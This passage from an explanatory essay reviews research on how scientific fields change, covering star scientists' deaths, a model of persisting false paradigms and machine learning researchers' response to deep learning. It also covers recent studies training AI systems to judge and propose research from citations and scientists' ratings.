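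Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging a star is enough to keep outsiders away. Their main evidence is that a star's death has a larger effect when the star was more eminent. The death of a star in the more-cited half raised non-collaborators' output by about 13 percent, compared with 4 percent for the less-cited half. When they divided the stars by NIH funding instead, the difference was larger, 18 percent against 1 percent.

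Grant money freed by the star's death could also explain the funding result. A star with several large grants uses money that other scientists in the area might have won. When he dies, some of it may become available to people who were never afraid of him. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the NIH awards grants across areas much wider than these subfields.

Outsiders may also be deterred for different reasons. One might expect hostile reviews, a fear close to Planck's complaint about Ostwald and Mach. Another might expect the star's large laboratory to solve the problem first, and may be making a sensible decision to work where there is less competition. Publication records can't distinguish these reasons, and the researchers did not ask scientists why they had stayed away.

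According to the American Economic Association, Azoulay said that explaining the growth will take more work. He and his coauthors doubt that stars deliberately turn newcomers away. They suggest that scientists in a star's field are more likely to agree on which questions to study and how, so people with other ideas don't expect to be taken seriously.

If they are right, the effect would be hard to notice from inside the field, because an idea that nobody submits leaves no record of rejection. A star could have this effect even while judging every manuscript fairly. An AI system that many laboratories use to rate research proposals could have it too. If researchers expect the system to give unfamiliar approaches low scores, they may stop submitting them. Nobody would then learn whether those approaches work, and the system would get no outcome feedback about them, however weak its anchor.

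### The colleagues a star leaves behind

Some subfields open up more than others after a star dies. Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields above and below the median on several features, using only the more highly cited half of the stars. The percentages show the change in non-collaborators' output after the death.

| Feature of the subfield | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
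| Papers are closely related in topic | +22% | +7% |
| Papers mostly cite work from the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Authors form a tight-knit group | +14% | +7% |
| Star's collaborators write many editorials | +16% | +9% |
| Star's collaborators sit on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Star's collaborators hold much of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Growth was smaller in the right-hand column in all six comparisons. Azoulay and colleagues caution that many of these differences are not statistically significant. The comparisons also overlap, because a tight-knit group that shares methods may well share grants too. The most striking number, the 8 percent fall where collaborators sat on grant panels, comes from fewer than a tenth of the subfields in this comparison, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of 23 percent to a rise of 11 percent.

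Together, the comparisons moderately support the idea that a star's colleagues can keep newcomers out. They also weaken the case against gatekeeping as an explanation, since a star who never sits on a panel may have friends who do. But the researchers describe these findings as correlations. Colleagues who hold most of the funding might discourage newcomers by using it to exclude them, or by doing excellent work that leaves less for others to do.

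Editorials are an imperfect measure of power over journals. Azoulay and colleagues used them because lists of editorial boards were hard to obtain for so many journals over 30 years. They found that every deceased star who had written at least five editorials was an editor, but so were two of the 16 they checked who had written only one to four.

The balance between insiders and newcomers may be quite different outside the life sciences. In particle physics, for example, a newcomer can't do much without access to very expensive equipment, and the people who control it are likely to succeed the star. Pure mathematicians need little equipment and often work in very small groups, so newcomers may not need to wait for a star to die. The researchers could test this only indirectly, by looking separately at subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which also require a large organization.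 The effects there were similar in size but too uncertain to settle the question.

### Evaluators who favor their own side

A group can keep an idea alive longer than any member's career if its members choose their own successors. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen even when every evaluator is only slightly biased.

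The idea came from a beetle experiment recounted in *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017). Entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour and expected the fitter species to win. Instead, sometimes one species died out and sometimes the other. Beetles eat eggs, and they are more likely to eat those of the other species, so whichever species got ahead tended to get further ahead.

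In the model, scientists follow one of two *paradigms*, or frameworks for research, and one paradigm describes the world better than the other. Established scientists train students, who adopt their advisor's paradigm and keep it for life. When a student applies for a permanent job, one established scientist, chosen at random, decides whether to accept them. The better paradigm leads to better research on average, so an impartial evaluator would accept students who follow it more often. But evaluators also favor candidates who share their own paradigm.

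If σ is the share of established scientists who follow the better paradigm, it changes over time as follows:

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)(p − q)

Here λ is the rate at which established scientists train students, p is the chance that a student who follows the better paradigm gets a permanent job, and q is the same chance for a student who follows the worse one. The better paradigm gains ground whenever p is larger than q. Both chances depend on who is doing the evaluating:

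p = 1 − αm and q = βm, where m = 1 + ε − 2εσ

An impartial evaluator would reject a student of the better paradigm with probability α and accept a student of the worse one with probability β. The bias, of size ε, cancels out when established scientists are evenly split between the paradigms, because m is then 1. When most of them follow the worse paradigm, m is above 1, so evaluators reject students of the better paradigm more often and accept students of the worse one more often.

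Suppose impartial evaluators would accept 60 percent of students who follow the better paradigm and 50 percent of those who follow the worse one. Without bias, the better paradigm always wins in the end. But if the bias is 0.2 and only 10 percent of established scientists follow the better paradigm, its students get jobs 53.6 percent of the time and the others 58 percent, so the better paradigm dies out. In this example, it survives only if at least about 22 percent of established scientists follow it.

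Better evidence can change the outcome. If a new instrument exposed more of the worse paradigm's mistakes, an impartial evaluator might accept only 40 percent of its students. With the same bias and the same 10 percent of supporters, students of the better paradigm would then succeed 53.6 percent of the time and students of the worse one 46.4 percent. The better paradigm would win from any starting share above zero. Akerlof and Michaillat call the probability that an impartial evaluator rejects a student of the worse paradigm the *power* of a science, by analogy with the power of a statistical test. Here it rises from 50 to 60 percent.

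Retirement and death do not appear in the equation for σ. Established scientists of both kinds leave at the same rate, so departures alone don't change their shares. This is surprising given Planck's principle, because nobody in the model changes their mind and the field can change only through replacement. Even so, deaths don't change the field unless the evaluators pick different successors. For the same reason, training an AI system on newer experts may do little to correct an old bias if the older experts chose the newer ones for agreeing with them.

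The assumption that nobody changes their mind is too strong, since most of the British scientists in Hull's study came to accept evolution within ten years. Such changes of mind would help a better paradigm survive. Akerlof and Michaillat's conclusion is most plausible where evidence is weak or ignored, because fewer people would then change their minds.

Two of their examples come from medicine, where doctors had evidence but did not use it to decide who could join the profession. William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, in the United States in 1892. In 1961, the surgeon George Crile published statistics from the Cleveland Clinic showing no better survival than with less invasive operations. Yet in 1968 radical mastectomy still made up 86 percent of surgical treatments for breast cancer. Trainees became surgeons by showing that they could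 perform the operation, whether or not it was necessary. A randomized trial confirmed Crile's findings in 1981.

The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Akerlof and Michaillat chose histories in which a worse idea had lasted a long time. Surgeons may also have kept operating out of caution or habit, without favoring trainees who agreed with them.

Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that the same kind of bias could explain what happens after a star dies. Their model fits the evidence about colleagues on grant panels fairly well. It fits the main effect less well because it gives every established scientist equal influence, so a single death would barely change anyone else's chances. To explain why one person's death matters so much, the model would need to give stars more influence than other evaluators, or let outsiders decide whether to enter the field.

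### Whether the stars had judged badly

Azoulay told MIT News that the study's conclusion "is not that stars are bad," though he thinks they may dismiss ideas from other fields too quickly and for too long. The data are consistent with that opinion but don't establish it, because they don't show which of the newcomers' ideas a star had seen or what the star thought of them. If outsiders mostly stayed away on their own, stars never saw many of those ideas.

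There is some evidence that stars had stayed with a subject too long. Subfields grew most after a star's death when the star's work in them had been losing momentum in the preceding years. But this is better evidence about the end of a star's work on a subject than about the judgment that made the scientist a star.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. For those who died at an advanced age, it was small and uncertain, perhaps because they had already lost much of their influence over their fields. This pattern also doesn't fit the idea that old age makes scientists a burden on their fields.

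Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping newcomers out can be useful. A young field may make faster progress if its members share assumptions and methods for a while instead of reopening every basic question. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. Because they can't tell from the data how much these benefits matter, Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. Some of the newcomers eventually become stars, and Graff Zivin predicts in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field* that they will become "arbiters of taste" in turn.

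The growth in one subfield also came partly at the expense of others. After a star's death, the non-collaborators who published in the subfield did not produce more papers or receive more grants overall, so their additional papers there replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere. The study can't determine whether the replaced work would have been less valuable.

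## How machine learning researchers responded to deep learning

A field can also change direction while its established researchers are still publishing. Machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data, did so after 2012. Before then, many leading researchers relied on statistical techniques such as kernel methods, which classify examples by their similarity to one another. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple computing units, was marginal, and many considered it impractical and theoretically inelegant. Then AlexNet, a deep network, became the first system with an error rate below 25 percent in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. According to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), even the contest's organizer called the result unexpected.

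*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) studied 5,359 scientists who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the field's two leading conferences at the time. It tracked their papers at both conferences until 2022. Computer scientists treat conference papers as full publications. A 2026 revision, with Lu as a third author, adds many checks and changes one of the main conclusions.

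### Measuring persistence

A scientist's *persistence* in a given year is how closely her papers from that year resemble all her earlier papers at the two conferences. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on a language model's comparison of titles and abstracts. A small set of papers tends to look unlike a much larger one even if the subject is the same, so the researchers compare equal numbers of papers. For a scientist with 20 earlier papers and 2 new ones, they compare the new papers with 2 drawn at random from the 20. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

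The score doesn't measure whether anyone took up deep learning. A scientist who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and kept working on them would count as persistent, while one who switched from one older statistical method to another would count as adaptable.

AlexNet appeared at NeurIPS in December 2012, so the study treats 2013 as the first year of the shift. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) provides an independent check on that date. It used a language model to label the methods that computer vision papers used or disputed in their abstracts. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of papers using hand-designed image features fell from 45 percent to 1 percent, and the share using deep networks rose from 0 to about 79 percent. Objections to the older approach first rose clearly above their usual level in early 2013. This fits well with a shift beginning that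 year, although no human readers checked the labels for these papers.

The main analysis estimates this equation:

impact = β₁P + β₂(P × After) + controls + scientist effect + year effect

To measure impact, Bao, Lu and Li rank each paper by citations among all papers from the same conference and year, then average the percentile ranks of each scientist's papers for that year. P is persistence, and After is 1 from 2013 onward and 0 before. β₁ is the link between persistence and impact before the shift, and β₂ is how much that link changed afterward. The scientist effect makes the equation compare each scientist with herself in other years. The controls cover her results in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of her collaborators. Measuring persistence requires papers from at least two years, which is probably the main reason only 2,739 of the 5,359 scientists are in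 this analysis.

### More papers, with fewer citations each

Before 2013, persistence had no measurable link with citations. Afterward, ten additional points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower (plausible range 0.8 to 2.8). This effect is small, since a scientist would have to be almost 30 points more persistent for her average paper to rank at the 45th percentile instead of the 50th. Persistence and the controls together explain only about 3 percent of the variation in impact.

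Persistent scientists also published more, both before and after the shift. Each additional ten points of persistence was associated with about 0.23 more papers a year before 2013 and 0.28 more afterward. Their papers showed no visible citation disadvantage before 2013, but after that they tended to receive fewer citations than others from the same conference.

Some of the link between persistence and output may come from how the study measures persistence. Ten papers give a steadier picture of a scientist's interests than one does, so years with many papers may automatically score as more persistent. The size of the link also depends on the method. A typical increase in persistence went with 0.25 more papers a year when the researchers compared texts from only the previous five years, but only 0.08 more when they compared the mix of topics in a scientist's papers.

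The citation penalty was close to zero for papers from 2013 to 2015 and then grew. By 2022, ten points of persistence were associated with a citation rank 2.8 percentile points lower than in 2012. The single-year estimates are rough, and only the 2022 estimate is clearly different from zero. The delay is plausible, since *From inference to prediction* (2026) dates deep learning's rapid growth across the sciences from 2015. A scientist who judged her direction by her citation rank would have had no warning for at least three years, although the ImageNet result was visible immediately.

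### Why most researchers settled in the middle

The 2025 version found that impact rose most, by about 25 to 50 percent, among scientists whose new work overlapped moderately with their old work. It recommended that scientists move toward the new methods but keep some connection to what they already know. The revised version tests this advice and doesn't support it.

Bao, Lu and Li divided persistence into ten bands and found no peak in impact in the middle. Scientists in the 50–60 band ranked about 3 percentile points lower in impact than those in the 30–40 band, and those in the 80–90 band ranked 8.5 points lower. Impact kept rising as persistence fell below 30, but few scientists were in those bands, and the differences there could be due to chance.

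The table groups the results after 2012 into four broader bands. A scientist-year is one scientist's papers in one year, and the last column shows the fraction of each band's scientist-years that were in the top tenth for impact.

| Overlap with earlier work | Share of scientist-years | Share of papers | Reached the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 25–50 | 59.7% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
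| 50–75 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| 75–100 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

The 25–50 band accounts for 68 percent of all top-tenth years, mainly because most scientists were in it. Scientists in the lowest band were somewhat more likely to have such a year.

The last column exaggerates the disadvantage of persistence, though. The study averages the ranks of each scientist's papers, so a scientist with one paper in a year needs a single hit to reach the top tenth, while one with eight needs nearly all of them to be hits. The most persistent scientists published the most. When the researchers multiplied each scientist's number of papers by their average rank, the most persistent scientists scored highest. So persistence after 2013 was associated with less recognition per paper but more in total, at least at these two conferences.

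Scientists may therefore have settled in the middle as a compromise between writing more papers and writing better-cited ones. They may also have avoided larger moves because learning new methods takes time. Employers and funders who count papers would have given them another reason not to move far.

These results seem to contradict the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found. A sudden shift may well reverse that pattern, but the difference could also arise because the study includes only papers that two selective conferences accepted. If a kernel specialist tried deep learning and wrote a poor paper, reviewers probably rejected it, so the failed move is missing from the data. This makes large moves look safer than they were.

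### Who moved least

The most productive scientists changed direction least. In the 2025 version, each additional paper a scientist had published in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence. Earlier citation success mattered much less, with a rank 60 percentile points higher the year before predicting only about 1 more point of persistence. The description of "previously successful" researchers as slow to adapt therefore applies mainly to prolific ones.

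Scientists also moved less if they worked in large teams or in teams whose members had often published together. After 2013, the share of new collaborators in the cohort's teams rose for some years, which suggests that many scientists learned the new methods by working with new people.

These estimates pool all 20 years, so they show that prolific scientists and established teams tend to keep their research direction, but not that deep learning in particular made them more resistant to change. Their persistence may not have been stubbornness, since researchers have little reason to leave a line of work that still produces several accepted papers a year.

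Another possible reason for slow adaptation is that some scientists couldn't afford the hardware. *The De-democratization of AI* argues that deep learning favored organizations able to exploit the large amounts of computing power it needed. Cost is less likely to explain why the most productive scientists moved least, since they presumably had better access to hardware than most.

Age doesn't explain much about how machine learning researchers responded to deep learning. Scientists' impact hardly changed over their careers, and their output rose slightly. Previous output and long-standing collaborations seem to have mattered more than age, although Planck's principle would lead us to expect older researchers to fall behind in a shift like this one.

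The 2025 version also reports that scientists with high impact in one year tended to have lower impact the next, and presents this as evidence that the shift was redistributing influence. The evidence is weak because the analysis compares each scientist with her own average, and an unusually good year will usually be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without a shift.

### Popular topics and researchers who left

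The citation penalty for persistence might only reflect falling interest in the topics that persistent scientists study. Someone who kept working on kernel methods, for example, would score as persistent and lose citations as the field lost interest in kernels. To test for this, Bao, Lu and Li used an algorithm to sort the papers into 30 topics and ranked each paper only against papers on the same topic from the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth but remained statistically significant. It hardly changed when they instead adjusted for whether a scientist's topics were growing or shrinking.

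The researchers conclude that topic popularity accounts for roughly a fifth of the penalty. The true share could easily be larger, because 30 topics are very few for a whole field. A paper on recognizing faces with hand-designed features might fall under the same topic as one on recognizing them with a deep network, even though the second would be far more fashionable.

Many scientists in the cohort also stopped publishing at the two conferences. The number with a paper there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of that drop comes from the study's design, which required every member to have published at least once by 2012 but did not require anyone to publish afterward. Low earlier output was by far the best predictor of leaving, and persistence did not clearly predict it. Those who left were also slightly earlier in their careers, at 13.3 years since their first paper compared with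 15.1 for those who stayed. If a new generation had been pushing out an old one, those who left should have been further into their careers than those who stayed.

To see how much the missing scientists could matter, the researchers put them back into the data with assumed results. The penalty would be slightly larger if the leavers had kept their own earlier level of impact, and would disappear if they had had none. The second assumption is too harsh, because other scientists went on citing the leavers' earlier papers, though less than those of people who stayed. The true penalty probably lies between these two estimates, so it is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

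Another check gives weaker support. The researchers paired 926 highly persistent scientists with 926 less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013. After 2013, the persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was only about one percentile point lower, which could be due to chance. This method gives each scientist one label for the whole decade, so it doesn't capture changes from year to year and could have missed a modest effect.

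### Whether citations favored deep learning by construction

Deep learning papers might have drawn more citations after 2012 whatever their merits, because more people were working on the subject. If one in 50 researchers on a subject cites a typical paper, that paper gets 100 citations in a subject with 5,000 researchers and 10 in a subject with 500, even if the papers are equally good. Ranking papers within a conference and year removes the effect of the field's overall growth, but not the advantage of papers on subjects with more researchers.

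Evidence from a neighboring field suggests that the size of a paper's audience strongly affects how often it is cited. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) studied papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with programs that handle human language. Papers at general machine learning conferences drew about 75 percent more citations than papers with very similar abstracts at NLP conferences. When he compared papers by the same author, the gap was 118 percent. Similar abstracts don't guarantee equal quality, and Jurgens makes no causal claim, but it would be surprising if quality explained a gap that large.

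Bao, Lu and Li acknowledge that they can't separate reviewers' preferences from real differences in quality. They argue that ICML and NeurIPS reviewers are leading experts, so their collective preferences are a meaningful sign of good research. The history described in the study weakens this argument, because the same community treated deep learning as marginal until 2012.

ImageNet is better evidence than citations that the field was right to change, because the contest measured errors on photographs, which didn't depend on what anyone chose to cite. But it is little help in judging whether a particular 2017 paper on kernel methods deserved its low rank, especially if the paper addressed a problem that deep networks handled badly. The citation penalty is therefore fairly good evidence that the field placed less value on work that persisted with older methods, but only weak evidence that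 such work was worse.

The pioneers of deep learning had themselves stuck with an unfashionable idea before it succeeded. Anyone judging by citations up to 2011 might have advised them to move on. And because the study covers a shift that succeeded, it includes nobody who abandoned a sound line of research for a new approach that failed.

### An opening without deaths

The fields that Azoulay and colleagues studied opened to outsiders after a star scientist died. Bao, Lu and Li argue that a field can open in a similar way while its established experts are still present, because a shift makes their expertise less valuable. The experts' judgment need not get worse. A specialist in kernel methods knew as much about choosing a good kernel in 2017 as in 2011, but fewer of the problems that interested researchers required that knowledge. A fixed collection of expert ratings could become outdated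 in the same way, even if every rating was sound when the expert gave it.

One of the study's checks gives mixed evidence on this argument. The researchers compared scientists whose earlier work was slightly closer to deep learning than the cohort's median with those whose work was slightly further away. After 2013, the closer group published 1.65 papers a year and the other group published 1.50. There was no clear difference in citation rank, although one would expect the closer group's expertise to have kept more of its value. The two groups may have been too similar for a difference to show.

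It is also unclear how much outsiders benefited. The share of first-time authors at ICML and NeurIPS was not noticeably higher in the first years after 2013 than before. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, which gave deep learning's supporters their own conference. But 65 members of the cohort, about 1 percent, accounted for 66 percent of the papers submitted to the first ICLR and 77 percent of those accepted. People who had already published at the leading conferences therefore did much of the early work of building a venue for deep learning. Over the following years, the topics at ICML and NeurIPS grew steadily more like those at ICLR.

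This history differs from Planck's account of his dispute over heat, in which sound arguments were ignored when famous scientists opposed them. An eminent skeptic could reject a paper on neural networks but could do little about a measured result in a public contest. This may partly explain why the field changed within a decade, well before most of its established researchers could have retired.

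### One unusually fast field

Bao, Lu and Li caution that deep learning was not a typical shift. Companies pushed it forward, researchers adopted it unusually fast, and the field publishes through frequent conferences, with citations moving quickly to newer work. These conditions probably made persistence hurt researchers more, and sooner, than it would in a field such as geology. A single case can't establish how often a shift makes persistence harmful, or how a scientist could recognize such a shift early.

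The rise of large language models offers a partial comparison. Jurgens followed 4,181 established NLP researchers and found that general machine learning conferences accounted for about 4 percent of their papers in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. The shift was similar across career ages. The share of papers at NLP conferences fell by 8.4 percentage points less among the most-cited quarter of researchers than among the least-cited quarter. As in the deep learning study, success seems to have slowed the shift more than age did.

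Mentors had some influence too. Students whose advisors published mostly at NLP conferences were more likely to begin their careers there. But each year's new students were less likely to start there than the previous year's, even after Jurgens adjusted for where their advisors published.

However, where researchers publish is a poor guide to what they work on. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers on large language models at ACL, the leading NLP conference, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. A well-known researcher who stayed at ACL could have adopted the new models as fast as anyone who left.

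## AI systems trained to judge research as scientists do

In machine learning, citations reflected what the field valued more clearly than the quality of the work. Developers now use similar records to teach AI systems research judgment. Tong and colleagues trained models on citations. In two other studies from 2026, a group at the University of Chicago trained a model on scientists' ratings of ideas, and a group led from Carnegie Mellon University compared AI proposals with the papers scientists later published. Nobody in these studies carried out the ideas the AI systems proposed.

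### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong and colleagues call their citation-trained models Scientific Judge. The training data are 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83 percent of them in physics. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, but one has more citations, by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the higher count. The model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations.

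During training, the model answers each question eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely. If six of the eight are right, training reinforces those six slightly and discourages the two wrong answers more strongly. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every answer equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

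The best model chose correctly for 82.7 percent of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. An answer counted only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 81.6 percent. The 11-pair difference could easily be due to chance, but matching GPT-5.4 is still impressive for a fairly small model. The test pairs were easier than many real decisions, though, because one paper always had at least twice as many citations as the other.

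A model could predict citations with little ability to judge research quality, for example by recognizing popular topics or famous laboratories. It isn't given authors' names, but the subject or style of an abstract might identify the laboratory. Tong and colleagues therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and appeared in the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were very similar. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets.

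These controls make it unlikely that the model learned only to recognize big names and busy fields, but they can't rule out subtler cues. A professor may write one paper with a student and another with a large company that publicizes it widely. Two papers on nearly the same subject may also differ in whether they use a fashionable method.

To test whether the judgment would last, the researchers used 904 pairs of papers from 2025, a year the training data did not cover. The best model's accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.1 percent. The gain was about as large for papers from the last four months of the year, which appeared after the underlying model's release, so earlier exposure to those papers can't explain it.

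The citation counts for this test date from July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old, so the test measures early popularity and can't show which papers will have lasting influence. It also covers just one year. A judge trained on machine learning papers up to 2010 might well have passed the same test on papers from 2011, then failed on papers published after AlexNet.

Some of the learned judgment carried over to unfamiliar fields. A version trained only on computer science papers improved by 6.5 percentage points in physics and 3.4 in mathematics. Training on all fields improved the same model by 16.8 points in physics, so most of the gain in physics had to come from physics papers. The fully trained model also improved by 5.6 points on biology papers, but that test had only 160 pairs, and a gain of nine pairs is too small to be conclusive.

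### Rewarding ideas with a learned judge

Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train a second system, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. For each paper it writes eight ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with each of the others. The reward for an idea is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

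reward = wins / (G − 1)

G is the number of ideas, so an idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7. Because the reward is relative, a group of eight poor ideas still produces a winner. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.001, instead of the 0.03 used to train Scientific Judge, though such weights are hard to compare across tasks.

Three general-purpose language models then voted on which idea had more potential, the one from the trained system or the one from the same model before training. The larger of two versions of Scientific Thinker won 81.5 percent of these comparisons, and 83 percent when the starting papers came from later in 2025.

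Much of that success did not depend on learning from citations. When the researchers replaced Scientific Judge with the same language model before its citation training, the resulting system still won 73 percent of the time. An even contest would give 50 percent, so the model without citation training accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. With the later papers, it accounted for 20.5 of 33 points.

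The evaluation is also partly circular. The three voting models predicted which of two papers would have the higher citation count, the same question Scientific Judge had answered during training. Scientific Thinker was therefore tested on the criterion it had learned to satisfy, though by different models. Using different models does help, because a trick that worked only on Scientific Judge would have failed. But language models learn from much the same text, and they may all overrate confident wording or fashionable terms.

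Tong and colleagues did find that the referees' majority vote picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. But a real paper's abstract usually reports results. If it claims that a method halves the error rate, someone has normally run the experiment. Scientific Thinker writes in the same style and can predict the same improvement without an experiment. A judge that has learned to favor impressive results might favor impressive predictions just as much. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest carrying out some of the ideas, which would be a much better test.

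### What scientists favor when they rate ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists directly in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. James Evans, who also coauthored the research on aging and disruption, led the project with Honglin Bao. The team took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and used a language model to extract each one's research question. Then 26 AI systems proposed answers without seeing the preprints' own answers. One question was why people repay small loans more reliably when a whole group is responsible for the debt. The human hypothesis was that members watch and pressure one another.

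Each author received five quite different AI hypotheses about the question in their own paper. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled the scientists who didn't respond in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI. But only about 6 percent of those invited took part, so they may still have been more curious about AI, or more annoyed by it, than most scientists.

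The AI systems hardly ever proposed that something has no effect, for example that group responsibility makes no difference to repayment. Scientists seldom propose such hypotheses either, but every AI system did so less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because the systems learned from published research, which leaves out most negative results. Much of what scientists know about failed approaches stays in notebooks and conversation, as tacit knowledge that a student can pick up in a laboratory but a language model can't.

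To find out what made scientists want to adopt an idea, the researchers compared ratings by the same person, so that generous raters wouldn't distort the results. Each extra point of rated probability raised willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A scientist would therefore be about as willing to adopt an idea that was two points more probable as one that was five points more novel. Scientists in biology and medicine preferred probable ideas somewhat more strongly than social scientists did, perhaps because their failed experiments cost more.

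Scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by using a language model to compare the texts, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Among ideas with the same quality ratings, a 0.2 increase in resemblance raised willingness to adopt by about 0.26 points. The researchers describe resemblance as the strongest influence on adoption, but that ranking depends on the units. A 0.2 increase in resemblance has slightly less effect than one additional point of probability.

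Scientists also rated ideas closer to their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Together with the direct effect of resemblance, these effects mean that an increase of 0.2 in resemblance raises willingness to adopt an idea by roughly 0.45 points. Eminent mentors may have a similar tendency, since many named protégés with careers like their own as their most successful.

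Some of this preference may be good judgment. The authors already knew how their own hypothesis had turned out, and if the data had supported it, they had good reason to rate a similar hypothesis as probable. They had also presumably chosen their hypothesis because it seemed better than the alternatives. To separate knowledge from self-regard, the researchers would need other experts who had not worked on the question to rate the same ideas.

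Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality about the same as junior scientists did. This looks like the resistance Planck described, but the effect is small. Scientists at the top of their field's citation ranking were 0.16 points less willing on the nine-point scale than those at the bottom. The gap was about half a point in social science and less than a tenth of a point in biology. It may also reflect an attitude toward AI rather than toward new ideas in general.

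### Training a model on the ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained a language model to reproduce the ratings. For each quality, the model gives an idea a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which idea a scientist rated higher:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, each idea has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and if A's score is one point higher, its chance rises to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' preferences, and pushes two ideas' scores further apart when a scientist's ratings of them differed more.

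The table shows how often different AI judges agreed with a scientist about which of two ideas was better. Skywork is a leading general-purpose *reward model*, a model that developers use to score other models' output. Deep Research is an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
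| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Deep Research, rating each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Deep Research, comparing the two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

When Deep Research rated ideas separately, it did worse than chance on novelty and feasibility, probably because it often gave both ideas the same middling score and a tie counted as a mistake. It did much better when it compared ideas directly. The study's summary reports an improvement of up to 27 percent, but the trained models beat these direct comparisons by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the trained models judged only ideas from their own field. Still, Bao and colleagues found that the direct comparisons changed when they reworded the question, which makes them an unreliable basis for training.

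The researchers also compared their models with human reviewers. Across 26,731 conference submissions, when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a different reviewer agreed 61 percent of the time. The trained models exceed that figure, but this does not make them better judges than reviewers, because their task was more consistent. They predicted how a single scientist ranked several answers to the same question, while the conference data mostly concern full papers in computer science, with different people reviewing each one.

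A system anchored to such ratings could learn the raters' preferences along with their knowledge. How much of those preferences it learns depends on which ratings developers use. If they train it on willingness to adopt, they build in the scientists' preference for probable ideas over novel ones. Bao and colleagues trained their model on novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so users can decide how much weight to give each.

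Separate scores help less with the preference for familiar ideas, because that preference also affects the ratings of feasibility and probability. A system that learns from thousands of scientists can't favor each rater's own work if it doesn't know who is rating. But many scientists in a field have similar ideas, so their preferences could add up to a general preference for what the field already does. If many laboratories relied on the system, they might also choose more similar research.

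Bao and colleagues draw a related distinction between a field's current taste and the process that changes it. They think a model can learn the current taste from ratings, but that the process will be harder to reproduce.

### Comparing AI proposals with what communities pursued

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems choose the same research as human communities do. The researchers gathered papers up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: efficient machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Six language models searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

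They measured agreement in references and ideas. For references, they divided the number of papers that both documents cite by the total number that either cites. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 sources and have 4 in common, the overlap is 4/36, or 11 percent. For ideas, one language model summarized each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which parts of the summaries matched, and rarer kinds of match counted more.

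Even human papers seldom match one another closely. Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another and found average scores of about 19 percent for references and 12 percent for ideas. The AI proposals reached about 26 percent of the human level for references and 18 percent for ideas, which means scores of roughly 5 and 2 percent.

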